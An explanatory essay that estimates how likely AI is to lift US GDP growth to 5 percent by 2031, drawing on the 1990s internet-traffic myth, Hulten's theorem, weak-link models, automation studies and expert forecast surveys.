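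In the late 1990s telephone and internet companies laid far more optical fiber than anyone needed, partly because of a false claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. Odlyzko (2010), in *off-topic*, a message to a mailing list for network engineers, found the claim in a US Department of Commerce paper from April 1998. The department had taken it from a software company's white paper, which attributed it to Mike O'Dell of UUNET, one of the largest carriers of internet traffic. Odlyzko explained in a later message that for most of the period from 1997 to 2001, O'Dell and his colleague John Sidgmore were talking about the capacity of UUNET's own network, not about traffic.

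The claim had once been true. The US government funded the main American network until the end of 1994 and kept precise measurements of its traffic, which was then about 16 terabytes a month. By the end of 1996, US traffic was about 1,500 terabytes a month, a doubling roughly every 110 days. Growth then fell back to about a doubling a year, the rate of the early 1990s. Coffman and Odlyzko, then both at AT&T, estimated the traffic for December of each year. The last column below shows what traffic would have been if it had doubled every 100 days from the same starting point.

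| Year | Estimated traffic (terabytes a month) | Traffic if it had doubled every 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 1997 | 2,500–4,000 | 19,000 |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | 240,000 |
| 1999 | 10,000–16,000 | 3 million |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | 37 million |

The popular claim that internet traffic was doubling every three months overstated traffic in 2000 by a factor of more than a thousand. Odlyzko's *Internet growth* showed that the claim could be rejected without traffic data. Doubling at that rate from the end of 1994 would have multiplied traffic almost 17 million times by the end of 2000. Shared among 500 million users, that would have been 1.5 million bits per second for each of them, day and night. Most people had modems that ran at 28,000 bits per second at best, and they used them for less than an hour a day.

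Companies nevertheless used the number in their business plans. In late 2000 James Crowe, the head of the fiber company Level 3, cited it to financial analysts as proof that the supply of fiber could not meet demand. Odlyzko thinks the belief surely helped inflate the price of optical networking shares, and may have done the same for technology shares in general. If the internet had really been growing sixteenfold every year, almost any price would have been worth paying to get there first.

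The correct figure was public for most of this time. In October 1998, Coffman and Odlyzko's *The size and growth rate of the Internet* put traffic growth at about 100 percent a year. Many engineers at the large networks knew this too. When Odlyzko asked the mailing list about it in 2010, the veterans said they had stopped believing the claim by the late 1990s but had kept quiet, some out of loyalty to colleagues. The claim was also useful to engineers who wanted bigger budgets, because rapid growth made them easier to justify. Newer people at small companies tended to believe the claim, since their own traffic sometimes did grow that fast. Managers of AT&T's internet business had been telling customers that traffic grew tenfold a year when Odlyzko convinced them, at the end of 2000, that it only doubled. Many of them seemed disappointed, although the lower figure meant that AT&T was gaining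 market share instead of losing it.

Evidence that seemed to confirm the story often turned out not to when checked. In 1998 the British academic network JANET doubled the capacity of its link to the United States and announced that users were quickly filling it. Coffman and Odlyzko looked up JANET's own statistics and found that traffic rose by less than a third and that average use fell from nearly 60 percent of capacity to about 35 percent.

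Shares crashed in 2000, when investors realized how far fiber capacity exceeded traffic. Some of the fiber from that period probably never carried any data, because companies later threaded better fiber through the empty pipes they had already buried. But traffic kept growing, and productivity growth stayed high until about 2004.

Even a forecaster who rejected the myth about internet traffic and used its true growth rate would have been wrong to turn that rate into a forecast of GDP. Traffic doubled every year, faster than for any other communications service. US traffic rose at least thirteenfold from 1996 to 2000, while GDP growth peaked at 4.8 percent. Traffic was also a poor guide to revenue. In 2000 the internet carried more than ten times as much data as American cell phones but earned less than half as much.

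### Is AI in the same class?

Arguments that AI will spread gradually rely heavily on the comparison with electricity. Rinehart (2026), in June testimony to the US Senate, called David's work key to understanding how factories changed. People who expect rapid transformation have serious reasons to reject the comparison.

One reason AI might affect the economy faster than earlier technologies is that it runs on devices people already own. A manufacturer in 1900 needed motors, wiring, a supply of cheap power and eventually a new building, whereas an insurer can give its staff an AI system over the internet within a day. That should remove part of the delay, and firms have started using AI quickly. But installing equipment was the less important part of the delay. Manufacturers could fit motors to old shafts fairly easily, but they gained little until they rebuilt the factory. The internet also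 ran at first on telephone lines and computers that people already had, yet Odlyzko found that new online products other than the web and its browsers still took about a decade to spread widely.

A better objection is that AI may do research, whereas electric motors did not design better electric motors. Jones grants that automating intelligence arguably has broader effects than electricity or semiconductors did, and that this makes a case for "this time is different." He replies that many earlier inventions also automated part of research, through better instruments and equipment, and growth stayed at 2 percent. I think his reply, as it stands, holds only if AI automates just part of research.

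No earlier technology took over nearly all the work of inventing, so past growth rates give no evidence about what would happen if one did. Jones allows for an acceleration, slowed by weak links, the hard-to-automate tasks that limit total output. Sarma and colleagues suggest that forecasters should revise the assumptions behind slower scenarios if AI comes to automate more than half of AI research.

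The last objection is that growth has accelerated before. Output per person barely rose for most of the millennia before 1800. Its growth rate in Britain then increased from a fraction of a percent a year to about 1 percent, and later US growth was faster still. Someone in 1750 who extrapolated from the previous 150 years would have missed the Industrial Revolution. Assuming that growth must stay at 2 percent is the same mistake, based on a shorter record.

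The Industrial Revolution is good evidence that growth can change permanently, but the British acceleration took most of a century, so it tells us little about whether growth can change within five years. Faster changes have happened in countries that were catching up. Japan, South Korea and China all grew by 8 percent a year or more for long stretches, largely by installing technology that richer countries had already developed. The United States would have to invent the technology and reorganize its economy around it at the same time.

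David defended the comparison between electricity and computers for years and later added evidence against skeptics who thought the two had little in common. Still, he and Wright warned against using the comparison as a timetable. They wrote that history could show it was too early in 1999 to be disappointed in computers, but not that a surge had to come, or when. The warning applies equally to people who expect AI to take 35 years because electricity did.

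### A starting probability

A forecaster can give each reference class a weight instead of settling which one is right. The longest lists of general-purpose technologies include about two dozen, starting with the domestication of plants, and historians usually count two great accelerations of growth, from farming and from industry. That ratio is roughly 1 in 12. The lists are debatable, and David and Wright worried that the concept was getting out of hand, so 10 percent is a fair round weight for the possibility that AI belongs with farming and steam power.

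If AI does belong with them, growth still has to reach 5 percent twice in a row by 2031. Given how long the Industrial Revolution took, a 20 percent chance of that is generous. If AI is more like electricity or the internet, the 2 percent figure for ordinary causes applies. Together:

0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 0.038, or about 4 percent

Someone who finds the argument about research more convincing might give the new class a weight of 30 percent, which raises the probability to about 7 percent. A skeptic who gives it a weight of 2 percent gets a probability a little above 2 percent. This difference is small compared with the gap between the 17 percent from the full postwar count and the 0.2 percent from the years since 1985, so the choice of years matters at least as much as the argument about whether AI is special.

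Reasonable starting probabilities for the four bands of average growth are 25 percent for little effect, 60 percent for an ordinary gain, 14.5 percent for a large gain and 0.5 percent for explosive growth. Of the 21 five-year spans since 2001, six averaged below 2.2 percent, 14 fell between 2.2 and 3 percent, and one, 2021–25, was higher because it began with the rebound from the pandemic. Growth averaged 4.3 percent from 1996 to 2000, which is a reason to expect large gains more often than that. Explosive growth has no precedent in the postwar figures, where the best five years, 1962 to 1966, averaged 5.9 percent.

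## Calculating how far AI must spread to change total output

The starting probability of 4 percent comes from counting past cases, so it does not reflect any evidence about how AI changes the cost of work. A forecaster can add that evidence by calculating how much of the country's work AI would have to do, and how much cheaper it would have to make that work, for growth to rise from 2 to 5 percent.

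### Hulten's theorem

The usual tool is a result that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. When a technology makes some tasks cheaper, the gain to the whole economy is roughly:

gain in TFP = cost share of the affected tasks × average cost saving

The cost share is the fraction of GDP that the country spends on those tasks. Suppose a country spends 5 percent of GDP on bookkeeping, and new software cuts that cost by 40 percent. TFP then rises by 0.05 × 0.40, or 2 percent, because the people and equipment no longer needed for bookkeeping can produce something else. Even a large cost reduction adds little if the country spends little on the task.

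The theorem gives the size of a one-time rise in output, not a new growth rate. A 2 percent gain that arrives over ten years adds about 0.2 percentage points to annual growth during that time and nothing afterward.

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, used the theorem to estimate what AI would add to US productivity in a decade. He multiplied four numbers:

- AI could speed up 19.9 percent of the tasks in the economy.
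- Using AI would be worth the cost for 23 percent of those tasks, which leaves 4.6 percent of all tasks.
- AI would save 27 percent of the labor cost of these tasks.
- Labor accounts for 57 percent of what such tasks cost, so the saving on their total cost is about 15 percent.

Multiplying 0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 gives 0.007, or 0.7 percent over ten years. The 27 percent is the average result of two early experiments, as Adhikari (2026) explains in *The AI Productivity Gap*. With AI, professional writers in one finished their tasks about 40 percent faster, and call-center workers in the other resolved 14 percent more problems an hour.

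### The same formula, 28 times the answer

Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, put newer data into the same formula and got about 20 percent. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks typical of their jobs, some without AI and the rest with one of 13 language models. Pay per task was fixed, so base earnings per minute measured speed. People with AI earned 81.3 percent more per minute, and each year of progress in the models cut task time by another 8 percent.

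Merali extended that trend to the middle of the decade. If people with AI start 1.813 times as productive and task times fall by 8 percent a year, after five years they are 1.813 / 0.92⁵ = 2.75 times as productive, a gain of 175 percent. Merali also dropped the 23 percent filter, arguing that running a model costs almost nothing compared with a professional's wages. That gives 0.199 × 1.751 × 0.57 = 0.199, or 19.9 percent.

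Both estimates use the same figures for exposed tasks and for labor's share, so the whole difference comes from the other two inputs. The table shows the effect of changing them one at a time.

| | AI worth using in 23% of exposed tasks | AI worth using in all exposed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 27% gain per task | 0.7% (Acemoglu) | 3.1% |
| 175% gain per task | 4.6% | 19.9% (Merali) |

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports that Aghion and Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's choices and arrived at about 0.7 percentage points a year. That is roughly 7 percent over the decade, ten times Acemoglu's figure and about a third of Merali's.

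Merali's 175 percent does not belong in the formula, because nobody can save more than 100 percent of what a task costs. Someone who works 2.75 times as fast spends 64 percent less time, and using 64 percent lowers the gain to about 7 percent. But that is too low for a large speedup, because people buy more of a service when it gets much cheaper. Adhikari explains that the natural logarithm of the speedup is the better measure in such cases, and it gives about 12 percent. Merali also uses the midpoint, which makes the estimate too low. The total gain over ten years depends on how fast people work in the tenth year, which on this trend is 4.2 times as fast as without AI. The logarithm of that gives about 18 percent, so Merali's two errors nearly cancel.

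The assumptions about use are harder to defend. The estimate assumes that every exposed task in the country will be done with AI by the end of the decade, and that an 8 percent yearly improvement, measured on tasks of 20 to 60 minutes, will last until then. For tasks that involved working in other software, such as building slides or spreadsheets, the yearly improvement was 4.8 percent and statistically indistinguishable from zero. But the participants had only a plain chat window, and AI systems that can use other software themselves might have done better.

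Acemoglu's filter looks too strict now that many workers already have AI subscriptions, but using a model takes time as well as money. Adhikari gives the example of a paralegal who earns $40 an hour and saves five minutes on a 20-minute draft. Setting up the tool and checking the draft for errors could use up those five minutes.

Anthropic estimates from records of how people use Claude that AI would add 1.8 percentage points a year to productivity growth, or 0.7 to 1.2 points after allowing for failures and bottlenecks. The estimate covers about the same share of wages as Acemoglu's but uses task speedups of 9 to 12 times. Adhikari suggests three reasons for such large speedups. People tend to bring Claude the tasks it is good at, Claude estimated how long each task would take with and without help, and the models have improved since the two experiments Acemoglu used.

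These figures mostly measure productivity, and output can rise by more because firms buy extra equipment when it becomes more useful. In the standard growth model, once firms have finished adjusting, the gain in output is the TFP gain divided by labor's share of income. With a labor share of 0.6, Acemoglu's 0.7 percent becomes 1.2 percent. Merali's estimate, about 1.8 points a year, becomes 3 points, which would lift growth from 2 percent to about 5 percent. So even the highest of these estimates barely reaches the threshold of the running question, and only if investment keeps pace with the technology.

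### Why one slow task can hold back the rest

A lawyer who drafts twice as fast still has to meet clients and wait for court dates. How much weak links like these limit output depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ. If the relative price of one task falls by 10 percent, firms' relative use of it rises by about σ × 10 percent. When σ is below one, the cheaper task's share of total spending therefore falls, and output still requires every task.

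The arithmetic is easiest when σ is 0.5. Divide all work into tasks that AI will make free and the remaining tasks. Total output Y is then given by

1/Y = a/F + b/R

where F is the output of the tasks that become free, R is the output of the remaining tasks, and a and b are fixed weights. In a competitive economy, the fraction of 1/Y that comes from a/F equals the cost share of those tasks, s. If AI makes F unlimited, a/F falls to zero and 1/Y shrinks to (1 − s) of its former value, so output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − s). For any σ below one, the factor is (1 − s)^(−σ/(1−σ)), a formula Jones and Tonetti derive.

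The table gives the number by which total output is multiplied when tasks with a given cost share become free.

| Cost share that becomes free | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| 33% (all office-type work) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 50% | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

At σ = 0.5, unlimited free software would raise the country's output by about 2 percent. Making half of all work free would double output, and making 95 percent free would multiply it by 20. The gains come late because each further step removes a larger share of the work that still limits output. Going from 90 to 95 percent doubles output, just as going from zero to 50 percent does. Jones illustrates this with a chain of 20 links, where making 17 infinitely strong may do little to strengthen the chain.

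The formula assumes that the people and equipment released from the free tasks do nothing else. If they all moved to the remaining tasks and did them equally well, free software would raise output by about 4 percent instead of 2, and making half of all work free would quadruple output instead of doubling it. In the short run the lower figures are probably closer, since a programmer cannot become a nurse or an electrician in a few months.

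Most evidence puts σ below one. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, the average in a review of studies of how easily firms substitute equipment for workers. Other recent studies find between 0.4 and 0.7. These figures also reflect firms replacing workers by automating more tasks, so the elasticity between tasks should be lower. Data on computers also suggest a low elasticity, without relying on a model. Computing power has grown enormously, yet the share of US business income that goes to computers rose only from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent. If computers could easily replace everything else, income would have shifted toward them.

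Merali's experiment also has a small weak link, the person using the AI. The strongest models scored up to 6 out of 7 on writing and analysis tasks when working alone, but people using AI scored about 4.35 however good their model was. So with the best models, the human made the result worse. Firms could remove this weak link by letting the AI work alone, but only where they trust it enough to stop checking.

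### What happened when machines took over work before

Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti wanted to know how much of past growth came from machines taking over tasks from people. In their model, each task goes to labor or capital, whichever is cheaper, and machines and people can improve at different rates.

Jones and Tonetti needed to know what share of tasks machines did in each decade, and no statistics agency records that. For this measurement, which they call "heroic," they considered hiring research assistants to search the literature but instead used ChatGPT's Deep Research, a tool that finds and reads sources. It listed 100 to 150 essential tasks for each sector, such as fitting tires or installing windshields in car making, and estimated how automated each task was at ten-year intervals.

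By these estimates, machines did 33 percent of tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023, taking over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. Machines also improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. So most of the gain from automation came after a machine took over a task, when performance on that task went from improving slowly to improving quickly.

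Jones and Tonetti then calculated what would have happened if machines had kept improving but had taken over no new tasks after 1950. At least 87 percent of TFP growth up to 2023 would have disappeared. The tasks that machines already did would have become so cheap that hardly any spending went on them, so further improvement would have added almost nothing. This is the same weak-link effect as in the table.

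The 87 percent figure is sensitive to the assumptions behind it. With σ at 0.1 the loss of growth is 57 percent, and at 0.5 it is 134 percent, meaning that TFP would have fallen. If ChatGPT's estimates of the speed of automation were twice the true speed, the advantage of machines over people would shrink from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti give no figure for lost growth in that case. The results have also changed between versions. *Past Automation and Future AI* (Balsinde, 2026), a summary of a talk Jones and Tonetti gave in February, reports that automation accounted for around half of past growth. The 87 percent figure appeared six weeks later in a draft marked as preliminary.

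They used the model to simulate the future in two ways, both of which let machines take over research as well as production.

In the first simulation, AI continues the historical pattern of private business. Growth rises to only 2.5 percent a year by 2075, and average income in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would have been without any acceleration. The results look the same for 75 years whether machines can eventually do every task or people must always do a few. Arguments over whether machines could ever do every task therefore have little bearing on a forecasting question that closes in 2031.

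In the second simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite around 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. If this simulation were right, the answer to the running question would be yes. But it starts around 2020 with growth at 4.2 percent, about twice the recent US rate, so its dates are too early for the actual economy.

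### Are Jones and Tonetti too slow?

Critics object that AI differs from the machines in the historical data. Bayesian Investor, a blogger who heard Jones speak, points out that the data end between 2017 and 2023, before AI that can learn many kinds of tasks had much effect on the economy. The blogger expects robots to match a typical person at general labor by about 2030, and growth to reach at least 30 percent a year by 2040. If robots can do all the work that production needs, people are no longer the weak link and a low σ stops mattering.

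*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) identifies features the model lacks. In the model, new ideas improve all tasks in the same general way, whereas companies would have a strong incentive to aim their research at the bottlenecks. The model doesn't separate AI research from other research, so it cannot represent AI that improves itself. It also leaves out digital workers, whose numbers could grow as fast as companies could pay for the computers to run them.

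In Jones and Tonetti's second simulation, the explosion takes about 40 years even with machines everywhere improving at the pace of computers. But that simulation is only as fast as the fastest industry in the past, and critics expect something faster. By a rough calculation, cutting the share of tasks still done by people from 19 percent to 1 percent in five years would require machines to take over about 45 percent of the remaining tasks every year. In the computer industry, at the top of Jones and Tonetti's range, machines took over a little more than 4 percent a year.

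A system that can learn any job might spread widely enough to change total output, because one advance would automate many tasks at once. Self-driving cars are a discouraging precedent, though. Jones notes that more than 20 years after they completed a desert course in a 2005 race, people still do most of the driving. He nevertheless expects AI to change the world far more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

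### AI that speeds up its own research

Acemoglu's calculation leaves out AI's effect on research. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this his biggest omission and argues that even a moderate shift toward computer-heavy research could double productivity growth. The case for explosive growth depends mainly on research because faster research could keep raising output every year, while cheaper bookkeeping raises it only once.

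Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the simplest version of this feedback loop. Once AI can do all AI research, better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, who find still better algorithms. But ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Whether progress speeds up depends on how many times the efficiency of algorithms doubles each time total research effort doubles. If the number is above one, each doubling of effort lets the same chips run more than twice as many AI researchers, and progress speeds up. If it is below one, progress slows down.

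*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that most technologies have feedback effects and that AI has had them for a long time. It reserves "self-sustaining acceleration" for progress that speeds up even when the supply of researchers and computing power stops growing. Companies already report that AI speeds up their research, but such reports don't show that this feedback could sustain itself.

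*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) applies the weak-link model to AI research itself. A self-sustaining acceleration needs AI to do a growing share of research tasks and to do them with less computing power. If AI only got more efficient, the tasks it could not do would hold back progress. If it only learned new tasks, a fixed stock of chips would have to spread the same total amount of AI labor over more tasks.

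Recent trends are fast enough to meet the condition on the share of tasks, but borderline for the condition on efficiency. AI efficiency has been growing about 2.5-fold a year and the number of researchers about 2.4-fold. The ratio of their logarithms gives 1.07 doublings of efficiency for each doubling of research effort, with a plausible range from 0.45 to 2.52. Both conditions held in 49 percent of 200,000 simulations, although Tadepalli warns against reading that as a probability. The model leaves out the computing power researchers need for training and experiments, which could be a further bottleneck.

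Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, extend the argument from AI laboratories to the economy. Progress in one field of research makes research in others more productive. Better software, for example, can help people design better chips. Higher output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two feedback loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI, fully automating software research and automating just 5 percent of work in other sectors leads within six years to a singularity, meaning output that grows without limit in a finite time.

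Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* gives rough odds of 50 percent that the software loop could keep progress accelerating by itself, 65 percent for chip design and 80 percent for chip production. The piece draws on mathematical work by Halperin and Houlden, two of the economists behind the simulation, so it is not independent support.

The weak-link objection applies both to AI research and to the wider economy. Research has slow steps, such as building chip factories and running experiments. Jones adds that a computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Even if AI research sped up greatly, the results would have to reach farms, hospitals and building sites before GDP rose much. Trammell and Korinek, who reviewed the theory, conclude that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth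 but that automating research alone might not.

Davidson and colleagues reply that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if machines take over tasks fast enough. That is true in their model and in Jones and Tonetti's, where growth also explodes once machines have taken over the last weak links. The dispute is therefore mostly about how fast machines can take over the remaining human tasks, which neither model can settle. Timing is also tight for the running question. The six years start only when AI does all software research, so a start at the end of 2027 would put the singularity at the end of 2033. Growth would pass 5 percent before then, but it would have to pass it by 2030 to produce two qualifying years.

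### What would have to be true for a yes

Raising growth from 2 to 5 percent for two consecutive years takes about 3 extra percentage points each year. If we leave aside a rebound from a slump and assume that AI supplies nearly all of the increase, the following conditions would have to hold.

- **Enough work at a large enough saving.** By Hulten's theorem, if AI halved the total cost of the tasks it took on, it would have to take on tasks worth 6 percent of GDP, or about $1.9 trillion, in each of the two years. If it saved only the 15 percent that Acemoglu assumed, it would need a fifth of all tasks each year, about as many as he thought it could speed up at all.
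- **Adoption within a few years.** Merali's ten-year gain would have to arrive in about six years to supply 3 points a year without help from extra investment. Firms would have to reorganize much faster than they did for electricity or computers.
- **Little human checking.** If staff have to review everything the AI produces, most of the saving disappears.
- **New work for the people released.** Laying off workers saves a company money but adds nothing to GDP unless they, or the money saved, go on to produce something else. Customers must also want the extra output.
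- **Growth in the weak links too.** Physical work, electricity, construction and government approvals would have to expand quickly, through robots or through people moving into those jobs. Otherwise even free office work would raise output by only about 19 percent in total, at σ = 0.3.
- **Output that GDP counts.** Free advice from a chatbot, or extra chips bought from abroad, would not bring the total to 5 percent.
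- **A research loop that reaches other industries, if ordinary adoption is too slow.** It would have to be self-sustaining and to be cutting costs well beyond software by about 2029.

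## Using published forecasts

Published forecasts can help check the 4 percent starting probability and the conditions for a yes. Hardly anyone has published a forecast that answers the running question directly. Most forecasts give average growth over several years, and some only describe a scenario, so a reader has to work out which question each forecaster answered before comparing them.

### The Forecasting Research Institute survey

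The most detailed source is the survey that Karger and colleagues ran from October 2025 to February 2026 with the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to make predictions more accurate. The respondents were 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Respondents spent an average of eight hours on the survey.

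Respondents gave probabilities to three scenarios for what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all five-day jobs of this kind, robots wash dishes as fast as people, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. It cuts years of research to months or days, outperforms all freelance programmers, paralegals and clerks, and can guide a robot in any home or factory. A capability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a person, whether or not anyone uses it.

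The table gives the average probabilities and the median growth forecasts. The last column includes the 80 percent range, from the median low estimate to the median high one.

| Group | Chance of moderate scenario | Chance of rapid scenario | Growth per year, 2025–29 | Same, if rapid | Growth per year, 2045–49, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 47% | 14% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% (1.0–7.0%) |
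| AI experts | 46% | 16% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 5.3% (2.3–9.3%) |
| Superforecasters | 42% | 13% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% (1.0–7.0%) |
| Public | 41% | 18% | 2.4% | 3.5% | 4.5% (2.5–7.1%) |

Without assuming any scenario, the economists also expected annual growth of 2.5 percent in the late 2040s. Raising growth from 2.5 to 3.5 percent would make the economy about 25 percent larger by 2050 than it would otherwise be, but 3.5 percent is still far below the 10 to 15 percent that Amodei has talked about.

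The survey's two growth forecasts would miss a surge in growth that came in the 2030s and then faded. The rapid scenario describes what AI can do by the end of 2030, but the first forecast covers 2025 to 2029, mostly before those abilities exist, and the second starts 15 years later.

The sample is also less eminent than the phrase "leading economists" suggests. Only two of the 69 economists came from the pool of well-known names, such as Nobel laureates. Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts, and about 3 percent finished the survey. Weighting the economists' answers to match the experience and location of those invited changed the results little.

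### What the respondents disagree about

Karger and colleagues broke down the total variance in the economists' growth forecasts for 2025–29 by source. About 84 percent comes from individual economists' own uncertainty, 16 percent from disagreement about how fast the economy would grow in a given scenario, and only 0.3 percent from disagreement about which scenario is likely.

The last figure is so small because most respondents think that even rapid progress would add only about one percentage point to growth. The economist at the 25th percentile gave the rapid scenario a 6.7 percent probability, and the one at the 75th percentile gave it 20 percent. If rapid progress adds one point to growth, that gap changes expected growth by about 0.13 points. For someone who thinks rapid progress would bring 15 percent growth, the same gap would change it by about 1.7 points. So the finding holds for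 economists who broadly agree that the effect is modest, but it doesn't show that a typical economist and an AI executive differ mainly over economics.

The calculation also combines the slow and moderate scenarios, so it counts some disagreement about capability as disagreement about effects. This flaw is minor, accounting for at most a tenth of the 16 percent by a rough estimate from the published figures.

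### Are the economists too cautious?

Economists most often justified their modest growth forecasts by noting that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. This is a good reason to expect little extra growth by 2029, but a poor reason to expect growth of only 3.5 percent in the late 2040s. In the rapid scenario, they expected generative AI to assist 24 percent of working hours in 2030 and 62 percent in 2050, yet their growth forecast barely rose.

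They also cited an aging population, lower immigration and trade wars. These help explain why the official baseline is about 2 percent, but not why AI would add so little to it. A better reason is that, in the rapid scenario, economists expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 59 percent in 2030 to 55 percent in 2050, which would take about 0.4 percentage points off annual growth. Shortages of power, chips and data centers are a limit for the next few years, but 20 years is long enough to build many more power plants.

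Karger and colleagues found that the fifth of respondents who expected the fastest growth by 2030 tended to stress AI-driven scientific breakthroughs, so the dispute over whether AI can speed up research divides the survey's respondents too.

Karger and colleagues concede that the economists may have anchored on past growth, because the survey prominently displayed historical data. The forecasts are at least consistent with one another. Weighting the economists' growth forecasts for the three scenarios by their probabilities gives 0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.140 × 3.3 = 2.5 percent, the same as their overall forecast. Any anchoring must therefore be in the forecasts for each scenario.

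Better evidence comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes as a monthly survey of experts, superforecasters and the public. In February 2026, LEAP used a shorter version of the same questions. The median economist gave the rapid scenario a 20 percent chance, twice as high as in the main survey, but still expected growth of 2.5 percent. Economists may have anchored on the chart of past growth, or they may think AI's abilities matter little for growth before 2030. Showing the chart to only half of the respondents would help distinguish between these explanations.

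Such questions are easy to misread. Respondents had to predict which scenario a panel of experts would later pick as the best match. The Forecasting Research Institute misreported one LEAP question of this type and corrected its report after readers objected, as the comments on its *Introducing LEAP* show.

### Official and institutional projections

Karger and colleagues compared their results with nine other growth forecasts for 2025–29, all from March 2026 or earlier. Eight were between 1.9 and 2.1 percent a year, including those by the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), the Federal Reserve, the International Monetary Fund and the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. The White House budget office forecast 2.8 percent. Its forecasts assume that the president's policies take effect, and faster growth makes the planned deficits look smaller.

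CBO needs one central path for its budget estimates. The path it uses has TFP growing by 0.8 percent a year in 2025–29 and 1.1 percent in the late 2040s, only a slight acceleration. Overestimating growth would make future debt look smaller than it will be, so the agency has reason to be cautious. A central path also doesn't show how likely a surge is, so official projections of 2 percent growth are weak evidence on the running question, even though they are good evidence about the most likely outcome.

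Projections of AI's own contribution vary more. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, estimated in September 2025 that generative AI would raise GDP by 1.5 percent by 2035 and 3.7 percent by 2075. That is about 0.15 points a year for the first decade and very little afterward, because the model treats AI mainly as a one-time improvement. Acemoglu's estimate is lower. OECD researchers expect AI to add 0.4 to 1.3 points to annual labor productivity growth over ten years in the countries most exposed to it. O'Neill and colleagues report that Goldman Sachs, a bank that earns fees when companies raise money, estimated that widespread adoption could raise world GDP by 7 percent over ten years, or about 0.7 points a year.

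None of these estimates implies that US growth would rise from 2 to 5 percent. They mostly describe AI as a tool that people use, so they offer little guidance on what would happen if AI could replace people in most jobs.

### Predictions by AI company leaders

In May 2025 Amodei said that AI could push unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within five years. The deadline makes this easier to check than most such claims. Economists in the survey expected 5 percent unemployment in 2030, and 6 percent in the rapid scenario. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted in June 2025 that "whole classes of jobs" would disappear while the world became far richer. That claim is much harder to check.

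Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued in October 2026 that US GDP could reach $44 trillion by 2030 under singularity-like conditions, according to EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026). The figure matches the extreme scenario in Anthropic's model, which assumes fast automation without giving evidence for it. The article also reports a Forecasting Research Institute survey in which roughly four in five respondents, whichever group they belonged to, thought that life in late 2030 would be broadly similar to life in 2026.

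Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who later started an AI investment fund, has suggested that economic growth could reach 30 percent a year or more by the end of the decade. He and the executives gain if investors believe them, and warnings about lost jobs also make AI products look powerful. But they have seen unreleased models, so their growth predictions deserve some weight, though less than their predictions about AI itself.

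A bet is harder to make for show than a forecast. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) describes a wager on whether US output per person will rise by at least 15 percent in a single year by the end of 2033. The economist Arnold Kling read the odds as four to one against. If both sides are betting sincerely, the side betting on the rise thinks its chance is above 20 percent, and the other side thinks it is below. The article also reports that the economist Gad Levanon expects average growth of 3 to 4 percent through 2031 if there is no recession, well above the official projections.

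### Track records

Forecasters have underestimated what AI would be able to do. In a 2022 tournament with 169 experts and superforecasters, the superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6 percent. AI won gold in 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that across four tests of AI, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7 percent and experts gave them 24.6 percent.

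The same people overestimated progress in climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would remove 0.32 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity also cost much more than either group expected. These errors may be the better guide to GDP, because economic growth depends on firms building and installing things as well as on how a technology performs in tests.

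However, even people who expect fast AI progress can underestimate commercial demand for it. At the end of 2024, 421 people, many of them junior AI professionals who expected very fast progress, made forecasts for 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that their median forecasts were close on most tests of AI, but that they expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach combined revenue of $16 billion a year, when the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They overestimated public concern, expecting 2 percent of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share.

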